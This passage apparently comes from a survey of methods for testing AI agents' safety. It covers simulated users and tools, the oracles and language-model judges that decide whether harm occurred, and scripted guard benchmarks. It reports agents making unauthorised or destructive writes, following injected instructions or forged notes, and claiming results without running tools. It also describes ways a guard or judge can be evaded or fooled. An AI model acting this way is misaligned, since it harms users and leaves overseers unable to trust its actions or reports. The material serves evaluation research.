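The overall scores overstate how well the models simulate changes in state. A quarter of the calls change nothing, so a simulator that never changed anything, like the canned replies in the last section, would score 25 percent. On calls that did change something, the models got the state right only 10 to 23 percent of the time. Turning on reasoning raised this to between 19 and 25 percent.

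Liu and colleagues call the drop a "state-change cliff". They later ran 1,300 more cases, 100 for each number of changes. Accuracy was 53 to 81 percent for one change, 22 to 39 percent for two and 1 to 6 percent for five. Accuracy depends on more than the number of changes, though. Most of the large updates that models got right in the original set repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten days in a row in a calendar.

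The models often left out side effects. When a call made three or more changes, including both creating a record and editing existing ones, 68 to 79 percent of failed predictions omitted the new record. For example, a server that deletes a file might also record the deletion in an audit log. If the simulator omits that entry, an oracle that reads the log will not detect the deletion.

On calls that changed the stored state, GLM-5 predicted the exact reply 81.7 percent of the time but the correct state only 21.3 percent of the time. So in at least 60 percent of these calls, the agent would have received the correct reply while the stored state was wrong.

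The results for refused calls, which matter most for the legal hold, are more encouraging. All seven models left the state unchanged in all 20 cases where the real tool refused the call. But 20 cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 percent, and the models had the code that contained the refusal. Even with that code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported one refused workout booking as a success.

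The scoring is also stricter than a safety test needs. A wrong timestamp fails the whole case, even though no model can infer exactly when the original code ran. Such values appeared in 23 to 28 percent of the failures on calls with three or more changes. A test program could fill them in itself. For GPT-5.4, this would raise accuracy on those calls from 19 percent to at most 42 percent, which is still poor.

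### What the constrained method gains

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues supply the state and the code at every step and train a small model for the job, a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters. Training on 6,230 examples from other environments raised its accuracy on the final state from 29.5 to 45.3 percent. The best of the large models scored 42.3 percent, but the difference is only 12 cases out of 400 and could be due to chance. On calls with exactly five changes, the trained model was right 2 percent of the time.

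The small model's savings are clearer than its gain in accuracy. Liu and colleagues replaced a group of large models with the small model in a system that generates training environments. The number of environments that passed the system's quality check rose from 191 to 204, and costs fell by more than 90 percent. They warn that the check may favour the small model because it overlaps with that model's training data.

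The experiment doesn't show how much the state and the code help, because the large models had them too. Most testers also wouldn't use a language model to simulate a tool whose code they have, since they could run the code instead. Language models are most useful as simulators when there is no code, but they are probably less accurate in that case because they have to infer the rules as well as apply them.

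### How errors add up over a run

As with coded simulators, even rare errors affect many long runs. If a simulator is right on 98 percent of steps and its errors are independent, the share of 30-step runs without any error is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

or about 55 percent. No model in EnvSimBench came close to 98 percent on calls that change the state.

Errors may not be independent, because some tools are harder to simulate than others. Suppose that all the errors occur in the tenth of runs that use one badly simulated tool, and that a fifth of the steps in those runs are wrong. On average, 98 percent of steps are still correct, but about 90 percent of runs are free of errors. At the other extreme, if no run contains more than one error, only 40 percent of runs are free of errors.

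Errors also cause further errors. If the simulator wrongly drops the contract from the folder, every later listing will be wrong too. An average over whole runs includes all these later errors, so it can make the first error look more common than it is. Liu and colleagues avoid this by starting each case from the correct state.

An error in a run doesn't always change the verdict. A wrong date on a file that nobody touches doesn't affect whether the agent deleted the contract, but a missing hold flag does. A tester who can't check every step should therefore check the facts that the oracle uses.

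### Simulated users

Many tasks require a person who answers the agent's questions. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. *τ-bench* has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The tools and databases are ordinary Python programs, so the language model simulates only the customer during the test.

The model that plays the customer, originally GPT-4, receives an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is, what they want and sometimes their mood. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, is sad and in debt, and writes very brief messages. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and ends the run by writing a stop marker. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct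 final state and whether the agent's messages contained the required facts.

This check works only if the hidden instruction settles every choice. If it doesn't mention a payment method, for example, the customer may pick a different one in each run, and a correct agent may fail. Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each task and rewrote the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They still traced four of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs they examined to faults in the customer's instruction.

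The simulated customer's wording differs from one run to the next, so τ-bench also tests consistency. GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25 percent. Yao and colleagues set the agent to choose its most likely output but let the customer's wording vary, which probably caused much of the inconsistency.

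### Comparing simulated customers with people

To test how realistic simulated customers are, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared them with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people for each task. The same GPT-5.2 agent also dealt with 31 different simulated customers.

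When people played the customer, the agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of runs. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 percent with one of them. With four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate people, the rate was below 63.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the models' trouble following the hidden instructions, not to greater realism.

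GPT-4o shows how a simulated customer can differ from a real person.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode without writing a full sentence, ran into an identification error and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

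Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. It averages four scores for how the simulated customer talks, one for how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with human customers, and one for how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, stronger models were not reliably more realistic customers.

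Prompting the model to behave more realistically didn't help much. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, which is closer to how people behave, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The comparison with people also has weaknesses. A GPT-5 judge removed human conversations in which the participant had not followed the role. This may have excluded some difficult customers and left a group that was easier than average. The success rates also depend on τ-bench's check, and participants judged 70.6 percent of the runs it counted as failures to be successes. The difference in useful service could therefore be larger or smaller than the 14-point gap in benchmark scores between people and the easiest simulator.

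### Customers who can say no

People who play customers have the same limitation as simulated customers: someone has told them what to want. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers, who were parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent eventually paid in 793 of these conversations.

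Chen took real conversations, cut them off just before one of the parent's messages and asked a model to write that message. A second model then labelled the real message and the simulated one on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. The main experiment compared 1,109 pairs of messages from 374 conversations.

The simulated messages were 0.40 steps closer to a purchase than the real ones for parents who never paid, but only 0.09 steps closer for parents who eventually paid. Among the non-buyers, simulated parents resisted in 13.5 percent of their messages, compared with 25.1 percent for real parents, and were considering the purchase in 40.1 percent, compared with 21.9 percent. The share of messages in which they were about to buy was the same for both. In one example, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked about the price.

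The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when real customers considered the purchase in 45 percent of cases and simulated customers in 75 percent. A developer who used these simulated customers to improve a sales agent would conclude that pitching works much better than it does.

Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The bias for non-buyers fell to 0.10 steps, but simulated buyers were now 0.19 steps too reluctant. The difference between the two groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that instructions can't solve the problem.

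This conclusion is too strong. Two customers can have identical conversations up to the point where one says "busy" and leaves and the other asks the price. Even a perfect simulator, given only the conversation so far, has no way to distinguish them, so it would write each reply half the time for both. Its simulated customer would seem too keen compared with the first customer and too reluctant compared with the second, which is the pattern Chen found. With the new instruction, the average bias, weighted by the real shares of buyers and non-buyers, fell from about 0.31 steps to about 0.02, so the instruction seems to have worked on average.

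The study is also limited to one service in one country, and no person checked the model's labels. It compares messages only where the real customer wrote one, so it can't measure how often customers stop replying.

### Consent and objections

All the success rates above measure task completion, and none of these studies measured whether simulated users change how often an agent does harm. But some of the differences they found affect consent, which many safety rules depend on.

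τ-bench's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it issues a return. The final database is the same whether or not the agent asked, so, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can break this rule and still get full marks. They also describe a simulated customer who approved a lamp that the agent had recommended without checking its features.

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples shows that consent can depend on who plays the customer. In an airline task, the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent has trouble finding the right booking. When a person played the customer, they refused to confirm the changes and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent pointed out that the booking was for a different trip, and the customer told it to add three bags to that booking anyway. If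 the agent had added the bags in both conversations, it would have acted without consent only in the one with the person. Zhou and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

An overly agreeable simulated user can also hide an agent's willingness to ignore objections. Suppose an agent overrides one objection in five. If 25 percent of real users object, the agent overrides an objection in 5 percent of runs. If only 13.5 percent of simulated users object, the measured rate is 2.7 percent, just over half the real one.

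A simulated user can also make an agent look less safe than it is. A careful agent might ask the employee whether to delete the contract despite the hold. A real employee would probably say no or call the lawyers, but an agreeable simulated one might say yes, and the test would record a loss that the real employee would have prevented.

A tester can decide in advance when the simulated user objects, instead of leaving this to the language model that plays the user. For example, the hidden instruction could tell the simulated employee to approve the clean-up and then withdraw permission after the first deletion. The tester would first confirm from the trace that the employee objected, and then check whether the agent deleted any more files.

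## How an oracle decides whether harm occurred

After a run with the shared folder ends, an oracle decides whether the agent did harm. The oracle can be a comparison of the final state with the initial one, a rule applied to the sequence of tool calls, a language model, or a person. All four should correctly judge the two simplest runs, in which the agent either deletes the contract under legal hold or never touches it, but each misjudges some other runs.

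### Four oracles for one folder

A final-state check tests whether the contract is in the folder after the agent has stopped. Suppose the agent deletes all three old files, then finds the legal hold and restores the contract from the recycle bin. The check returns "safe", although the agent broke the hold and could easily have lost the file for good. The check also misses harm that leaves the folder unchanged, such as emailing the contract to a competitor. If it tests only for the file's name, it will even pass a contract that the agent has emptied.

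A rule over the sequence of calls, such as "no call to `delete_file` may target the contract", detects the deletion whatever happens afterwards. But it covers only the methods of deletion its author thought of. An agent can move the contract to the recycle bin and then empty the bin without ever calling `delete_file` on it. Rules about order can also miss harm. If the agent must read a file's details before deleting it, an agent that reads the hold flag and deletes the contract anyway has complied.

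Sequence rules can also miss a permitted call that the agent makes once too often. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, describe a run in which an agent checked out the same purchase twice. The run passed the checks on required calls, call order and reply content, and failed only the state check, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. The benchmark has 555 business tasks, and a run succeeds only if it passes every check that its task declares. Banerjee and colleagues found that judging four systems by their replies alone overstated their success rates by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

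A language-model judge that reads the policy and the transcript can recognise that emptying the recycle bin destroys the contract, even without a list of forbidden calls. But it can also accept an unsupported excuse. If the agent writes that the hold "appears to relate to a closed case" and then deletes the contract, the judge may rate the deletion as reasonable, even though nothing in the folder mentions a closed case.

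A human reviewer might accept the same excuse. Reviewers with the wrong idea of what should have happened also fail agents that behaved correctly. Suppose the reviewer's notes say only "old files cleared" and don't mention the hold. The reviewer would then fail the agent that kept the contract, because it left an old file behind. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found four errors of this kind in a sample of 85 runs. The agents had correctly declined to book an occupied slot or to cancel an event that didn't exist. At least two of the three annotators marked each of these runs wrong, because their reference text was written as if the action had taken place.

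### Checking every write

Deleting the contract and restoring it leaves the folder as it was, but it also leaves two changes in the trace. The oracle in *Task Success Is Not Enough* would find both, because it checks every change the agent made as well as the end result. (AppWorld, an earlier benchmark, looks for unexpected changes with tests on the state.) It is an ordinary program, with no language model, and it works in four steps:

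1. It extracts the agent's successful writes, meaning calls that changed something. It records each one in a standard form: the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed, and whether anyone outside the organisation can see the change. It skips reads, failed calls and calls that had no effect.
2. It replays these writes in order on the initial state $s_0$ and so obtains a final state.
3. It checks whether this final state meets the conditions for the user's goal.
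4. It compares every write with the list of writes that the user authorised.

If $W(\tau)$ is the set of writes in the trace, $E$ the set that the user authorised and $I$ a small set of bookkeeping writes, such as marking an email as read after answering it, then the unauthorised writes are

$$U(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (E \cup I)$$

The run contains a violation if $U(\tau)$ is not empty. When a request is ambiguous, $E$ is empty, so anything the agent writes before it asks a question is a violation.

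In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. The agent replies to the email and then comments on an internal ticket about the same fault. The replay shows that the reply exists, so the agent has met the goal. The reply is in $E$ but the comment isn't, so the oracle also reports a violation, which it labels as internal because no outsider can see the ticket. Four of the eleven models made this extra comment.

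In the shared folder, $E$ would contain the deletion of the two old files that are not on hold, so deleting and restoring the contract would add two unauthorised writes. But this oracle discards failed calls and reads. It therefore would not flag an agent that tried to delete the contract and was refused, or one that opened confidential files it had no reason to see. And because the replay follows the benchmark's rules about what each call does, a simulator that wrongly permits a deletion will permit it again in the replay.

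Of 2,211 runs, 15.2 percent contained at least one unauthorised write. The rate was 8.4 percent on the other tasks but 38.8 percent on the ambiguous ones, even though every model had been instructed to ask instead of guessing. About half of the runs with a violation included a change that outsiders could see. Models that were equally good at the tasks could differ widely in how often they made unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal about 88 percent of the time, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

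On the unambiguous tasks, most violations occurred in runs that failed, although the paper stresses those in runs that succeeded. Of the 145 runs with an unauthorised write, 85 missed the goal and 60 met it. Agents made unauthorised writes in about 36 percent of failed runs and 4 percent of successful ones. The same mistake can cause both problems, since an agent that answers the wrong email misses the goal and also makes a change nobody asked for.

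A program gives the same verdict every time, but someone still has to decide what the user authorised. Three annotators who had not worked on the benchmark judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 writes, without seeing the oracle's verdicts. They reached a majority yes or no on 78 writes and agreed with the oracle on 72 of those, or 92 percent. On the other six, the oracle had flagged a write that the majority thought the user had authorised. The annotators reached no majority on the remaining 28 writes, so the 92 percent covers only the clearer cases. Across all 106 writes, a majority confirmed the oracle's verdict on 68 percent.

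The headline violation rate also depends on which writes count as violations. It falls from 15.2 percent under the strict rule to 7.6 percent under a lenient rule that counts only writes visible to outsiders. The ranking of the models changes less, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two rules.

A developer who checks only whether the agent achieved the goal can misjudge a safeguard. In a trial on 115 of the tasks, an extra instruction told the agent to ask before any external write and before any write to something the user hadn't named. GPT-5.4's violation rate fell from 18.3 to 5.2 percent, and its goal rate fell from 95.7 to 79.1 percent. Checking only the goal would reveal the drop in goal rate but not the drop in violations. Some of the drop in goal rate is probably an artefact, since nobody in this benchmark answers the agent's questions.

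### Harmful words and harmful effects

An agent can agree to do harm and never do it, or do harm without agreeing to anything. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures harmful words and harmful effects separately. Its 600 synthetic cases are attacks on an agent, such as instructions hidden in a web page or a false entry planted in the agent's memory. In the shared folder, the attack could be a forged note saying the lawyers have lifted every hold.

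The model first answers each case in text, with descriptions of tools but no working tools. GPT-5.4 judges whether the answer goes along with the attack, for example by saying "I'll delete the contract too." An audit then checks the answers that failed for more specific evidence: a leaked secret, access to a protected object, a commitment to an unsafe action, or a corrupted memory entry. Separately, Tian and colleagues run matching cases in a sandbox with working tools, where a program checks whether files, emails, databases or memory have changed in a harmful way.

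They tested five models on all 600 cases without any added defences, which gives 3,000 results for each measure.

| Measure | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer goes along with the attack | 840 | 28.0% |
| The answer also contains evidence of harm | 504 | 16.8% |
| The sandbox records harm | 124 | 4.1% |

A leaked secret does harm as soon as the model writes it down. The rest of the audit evidence records only what the model said it was doing or would do, so an oracle has to check the sandbox to see whether anything changed.

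The choice of measure also affects how models compare. GPT-5.5 went along with the attack more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.7 (143 cases versus 54), but the difference was much smaller when the audit looked for evidence of harm, which it found in 40 of GPT-5.5's answers and 32 of Claude's.

Tian and colleagues then matched text and sandbox results case by case across 12,000 pairs, this time including three sets of defensive instructions. The sandbox recorded harm in 347 pairs, and the text answer had passed in 291 of those (84 percent). The text and sandbox results come from separate model calls with different prompts and tools, so they warn against counting the 291 pairs as errors by the text judge.

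The text check passed about 85 percent of all the pairs, so a check unrelated to what happened in the sandbox would have passed about the same share of the harmful ones, close to the 84 percent observed. Sandbox harm occurred in 3.1 percent of the pairs that failed the text check and in 2.9 percent of those that passed. In this benchmark, a model's result on the text check was almost useless for predicting whether it would do harm in the same case with working tools.

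### Testing for harm by running code

A sandbox is useful only if the tester has a program that can recognise the harm, and writing one for every case is slow. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write these programs, starting from 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks that already had correctness tests. A model changed a task's instructions slightly, leaving something unstated or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for one particular harm. An agent then attempted the task. If its work was correct and the harm test also detected damage, the case went into a pool. Otherwise, the model revised its proposal, with up to five attempts in total. Two models scored the 1,046 cases in the pool for quality, and the best 150 became the benchmark.

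From then on, the verdict doesn't depend on any model's judgment. When an agent has finished, the two hidden tests run on the files it leaves behind. In one case, the user wants a script that adds the contents of `file2.txt` to `file1.txt` and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying `file2.txt`. The merged file is right, so the run passes the correctness test, but the harm test detects that `file2.txt` has lost its contents.

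Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average, these models completed 95.1 percent of the tasks correctly. They completed 58.2 percent of all tasks while causing the harm and only 37.0 percent without causing it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of safe completion, at 44.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, at 26.7 percent.

These rates don't predict how often the models do damage in ordinary work, because the benchmark includes only cases in which some agent had already done the harm. Human reviewers also checked 25 of the 150 cases and considered 21 valid, meaning the request was realistic, the harm went beyond what the user would expect, and the test worked. If the same share of the whole benchmark, 16 percent, is invalid and every invalid case counted as harm, the rate on the valid cases would still be about 50 percent.

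The tests examine only the final files, so they have the same gap as the simple check on the contract. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests would miss an agent that widened the access permissions on a file and later restored them. Each case also tests for only one harm, so the tests don't count any other damage.

### A judge with the evidence in front of it

Testers often use a language model to judge whether an agent followed policies that are hard to turn into a program. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many violations such a judge misses. Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 86 forbid particular actions, such as emailing someone the task never authorised or deleting a scheduled job that the request doesn't cover. A program normally checks these rules against the agent's calls and the simulated services' logs.

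Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. They withheld only the server logs and the record of the final state. They later repeated the experiment with the logs included and ran the original version on more models.

| Agents tested | What the judge received | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
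| 5 models | Transcript | 12 of 27 (44%) | 0 of 50 |
| 5 models | Transcript and server logs | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 50 |
| 14 models | Transcript | 37 of 96 (39%) | not reported |

Even with the logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The missed violations included unauthorised transactions and irreversible actions that the agent took before the user had confirmed them. The judge had both the rules and the agent's calls but failed to match them. According to Ye and colleagues, it sometimes explained the agent's behaviour away.

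Better evidence therefore doesn't fix unreliable judgment. Server logs are much more useful to a program that searches them for a forbidden deletion than to a model that has to find the deletion in a long text and then decide that it matters. If a policy can be written as a rule, such as "delete nothing that carries a hold flag", a program should apply it. A model can then judge what the rules don't cover, such as whether the agent's closing message misled the employee. Gemini 3 Flash did much better on open-ended questions like this, which were mostly about the quality of the work, and matched human scores on 191 of 200 items.

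The experiment tested only one judge model, and a stronger one might miss fewer violations. However, a judge that receives a redacted transcript has even less evidence.

The miss rates also depend on the reference labels, because the 27 and 96 violations are only those that the grading program found. If an agent does harm that no rule describes, the run counts as clean, and a judge that flags the harm gets no credit for it. Ye and colleagues had some of the labels checked by two annotators who didn't know which oracle had flagged a run. The annotators agreed with the program on all 12 safety violations that the judge had missed, but they confirmed only 48 of the 50 cases they reviewed that both the program and the judge had passed.

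Two errors in 50 can matter because clean runs are far more common than violations. If the program missed a problem in 4 percent of the roughly 2,000 traces from the first five models, it would have missed about 80 problems, compared with the 27 safety violations it found. This is a rough indication, because the 50 cases were not a random sample and Ye and colleagues don't separate safety problems in them from failures to recover after a tool error.

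### When the reference answer is wrong

A program that applies its rules perfectly still gives the wrong verdict if its answer key is wrong. Gurram re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 agents that used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The benchmark's reference text for each task described the task instead of answering it, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The original scoring rule accepted any answer that contained one of the reference's first few longer words, so any answer containing "weather" would pass for that task.

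Gurram replaced this word-matching rule with a program that checks which tools the agent called, what values it gave them, what state resulted, and whether the figures in the answer match the tool results. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent with the rule and 5.6 percent with the program. The model rarely ran a tool. This was partly because, when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call.

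The choice of oracle also changed how the models ranked. The rankings of seven models under the two scoring methods had a correlation of 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The choice of scoring method also changed the result of an experiment. Gurram altered one value in the agent's first tool call, such as changing London to Manchester, and compared each of 1,085 altered runs with a normal run of the same task by the same model. When a program scored the answers, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. When a panel of three language-model judges scored them, it rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and under the word-matching rule it fell slightly. A researcher who relied on the judges would have concluded that a wrong value hardly matters. However, the judges were comparing answers with uninformative reference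 texts, and a judge with the correct tool results might have noticed the effect.

The benchmark also stored a "correct" sequence of calls for each task, and in 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify, this sequence contradicted the user's request. The software that created the tasks had often picked random values separately for the request and the answer key, so the two could name different products or numbers of forecast days. Scoring against the stored sequences would have cut the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8 to 27.5 percent. In a safety test, a similar error could put the legal hold on one contract and name another in the answer key, so an agent that protected the right file would fail.

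Human labels don't remove the problem if the reviewers use the same faulty references. Gurram's three annotators agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the program's in 18 of the 85 sampled runs. The replayed tool results supported the program in 16 of these cases, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The program relies on the same replayed results, so this was not an independent test of it, but it does show that reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

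### What an imperfect oracle does to a harm rate

The effect of an oracle's errors on a benchmark score depends on two numbers. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of harmful runs that the oracle flags. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of safe runs that it passes. If an agent does harm in a share $p$ of its runs, the oracle will report the rate

$$q = p \cdot Se + (1 - p)(1 - Sp)$$

The first term counts the harmful runs that the oracle catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

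The Claw-Eval judge caught 59 of the 96 violations by the 14 models, a sensitivity of 61.5 percent. Its specificity is less certain. It would be 96 percent with two false alarms in 50 clean runs, and 100 percent with none. If the specificity is 95 percent and the agent does harm in 100 of 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 61 of the harmful runs and 45 of the 900 safe ones, so the measured harm rate would be 10.6 percent.

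That is very close to the true 10 percent, but only because the missed violations and false alarms happen to cancel out, which they don't at other true rates. About 42 percent of the flags are false, and 39 harmful runs went unnoticed. A developer who studied the flagged runs to learn what the agent does wrong would spend much of the time on harmless runs.

| True harm rate | Reported harm rate | Share of flags that are false |
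|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% | 89% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 42% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 16% |

This judge overstates the harm rate of safe agents and understates that of dangerous ones. If one agent does harm in 1 percent of runs and another in 10 percent, the first agent's reported rate is about half the second's, when it should be a tenth.

A tester who knows the sensitivity and the specificity can work backwards from the reported rate:

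$$p = \frac{q - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, because most runs are safe and even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. A judge that raises no false alarms in 50 clean runs could still have a specificity as low as about 93 percent. With a reported rate of 10.6 percent, the true rate would be 6.7 percent if the specificity is 93 percent and 17.3 percent if it is 100 percent. Fifty clean runs are therefore too few to correct the score with any precision.

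The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every agent. If one agent gives more persuasive reasons for its actions, the judge may miss more of its violations, and that agent will look safer than another that does the same amount of harm. To check for this, a tester can re-score a random sample of each agent's runs with a more reliable oracle. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because any harm it missed will be in those runs.

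## Scripted policies and recorded agent traces as test material

To measure how often a judge misses harm, a tester needs harmful runs with a known correct verdict. A careful agent produces few of these. If it deletes a protected contract in 1 percent of clean-ups, the tester needs about 20,000 clean-ups to collect 200 deletions. A short program that always deletes the contract produces the same number in 200 runs. Testers therefore often use fixed material, either a script (behaviour programmed in advance) or a recorded trace of an earlier run. In a live run, by contrast, the agent under test chooses every action itself, even if the tools are simulated.

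### Where scripts enter a test

A scripted agent tests the components around an agent, such as a judge or a guard (a program that checks each tool call and can block it before it runs). In the legal hold example, one script deletes the contract and another leaves it alone, so the oracle should return "harmful" for the first and "safe" for the second. Zhu tested an oracle in a similar way, with 2,000 tampered traces. It rejected all of them, so its true failure rate for tampering of that kind is probably below 0.15 percent. The result doesn't cover other kinds of tampering.

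A script can also play the user, such as the employee who withdraws permission after the first deletion. Every agent then faces the same objection in the same words at the same point, whereas a language model playing the employee might vary the wording or timing. But the script can't answer a question its author didn't expect. If the agent asks which folder the employee means, the next scripted line may make no sense.

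Attacks are often scripted too. A tester might show every agent the same forged note about the legal hold. A real attacker whose note failed would write a better one, so a fixed attack tends to make an agent look more resistant than it would be against a persistent attacker.

A script's author knows the correct verdict in advance, can produce rare events at will, and can repeat a run exactly or change one detail of it. But a scripted agent makes only the mistakes its author thought of. A real agent might misread 03/04/23 as a date in March instead of April and delete a file a month too early, and few authors would think to script that mistake. The author also decides how often the scripted agent does harm, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate a real agent's.

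### A guard benchmark without a language model

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, used only scripted calls to test a guard that sits between the caller and the tools. The guard can allow a call, deny it, send it to a person for approval or alter it, for example by removing a secret from the output. When it denies a call, it also returns a hint about how to fix it.

Each line of the test files describes one tool call, its arguments and often the expected result. A program sends these calls to simulated tools in order, changing 20 percent of the eligible calls into misuse, such as an attempt to read a private key outside the workspace or a shell command that wipes a disk. It also adds tool failures. In the harsh setting, for example, 10 percent of calls time out. Fixed random seeds make every run repeatable, and the test needs no language model.

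Sigdel and Baral compared five levels of strictness, each with 45 runs.

| Guard | Injected unsafe actions blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Checks argument types | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Also allows or forbids whole tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Also limits arguments, retries and cost | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Also asks for approval and removes secrets | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

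The script gives an exact count of the unsafe actions the guard should have blocked, which a live agent could not provide. In the scripted test, checking argument types blocked nothing, even though the injected misuse includes invalid values, such as a timeout of −1, that a type check should reject.

The fall in completed tasks, which amounts to 16, 6 and 3 runs out of 45, is harder to interpret. Most runs failed even without a guard, because the injected faults and misuse spoil many of them. Blocking a small share of harmless calls can also stop many tasks. If each harmless call had an independent 6.7 percent chance of being blocked, about half of all ten-call runs would lose at least one call.

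A program that replays a list of calls can't respond to the guard's hints. A language model told to use a path inside the workspace might do so and finish the task, or it might learn from the denial how to get around the guard. The benchmark therefore measures how well the guard detects prepared misuse, but not how much work an agent would get done, or how much harm it would do, with the guard in place.

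### The same actions in two worlds

Zhu combines scripts with real models in *SwarmSafe-Delta* to test whether advice from one agent makes another break a rule. In the main experiment, one model plays a team of two specialists, a coordinator and an executor. The coordinator writes a recommendation, which Zhu saves so that every comparison uses the same text. The executor receives the recommendation, a neutral placebo message in the same format, or no message.

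The executor's only decision is which of three prepared action scripts to use: do the required check and then act, act immediately, or do nothing. A program runs the chosen script in both of Zhu's paired worlds, which differ in one policy fact, such as whether an approval exists.

Zhu used 48 such tasks with four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and repeated each combination five times. In these tasks, the executor could choose the safe script without any message.

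| Message to the executor | Violations when the fact is missing | Tasks completed when the fact holds |
|---|---|---|
| Real recommendation | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Placebo | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| None | 1.0% | 55.9% |

Real messages led to more violations and also to more completed work. An executor that received no message often did nothing, which kept its violation rate low. In a separate set of 12 tasks, Zhu withheld information that the executor needed to act safely. On these tasks, the real message raised safe completion from 14.6 to 88.7 percent and reduced violations from 10 percent to none. Zhu designed the tasks to depend on the message, so the result shows that the method can detect a helpful message but not that messages usually help.

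In a follow-up with 959 saved recommendations, the executor chose to check first 702 times (73.2 percent), to act at once 218 times (22.7 percent) and to do nothing 39 times (4.1 percent). In the world without the policy fact, the rates of safe completion and violation were also 73.2 and 22.7 percent. Once the executor had chosen, therefore, the scripts and the rules of the two worlds determined the outcome. This removes all noise from the tools, but it also makes the outcomes only as realistic as Zhu's rules.

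Almost all the violations came from bad advice by the coordinator. The executor broke the rule in 218 of the 219 cases where the coordinator recommended acting at once, and in none of the 713 cases where it recommended checking first. Claude Sonnet 5, as coordinator, never recommended acting at once. The average violation rate therefore depends mostly on how often the coordinators gave bad advice, and Zhu does not offer it as an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

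Pairing the runs reveals changes that don't appear in the averages. Withholding the recommendation removed 209 of the 218 violations but led to 31 new ones in other cases, for a net reduction of 178. Some of these changes are chance, because a model that chooses between scripts may choose differently each time, even though each script repeats exactly. When Zhu sent executors exactly the same prompt again, they changed their choice in 14 of 192 cases.

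The executor also never receives the result of the check. A real agent that reads the hold flag has to decide what to do next and might ignore or misunderstand the flag. Zhu's script for checking first already contains the correct next step, so the experiment can't measure these failures.

### Recorded traces and composed ones

A recorded trace contains mistakes that nobody planned, along with whatever the tools returned during the run. Many judges can read the same trace, so a tester can compare them without running the agent again. But the trace covers only one agent, with the instructions and tools it had at the time. It may also lack information that the verdict depends on, such as who owned a deleted file.

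Some benchmarks of "trajectories" consist of invented traces rather than recorded runs. A writer, usually a language model, composes the request, tool calls, tool results and replies. These traces can test whether a judge recognises a particular harm, but they are not evidence that any agent would cause it.

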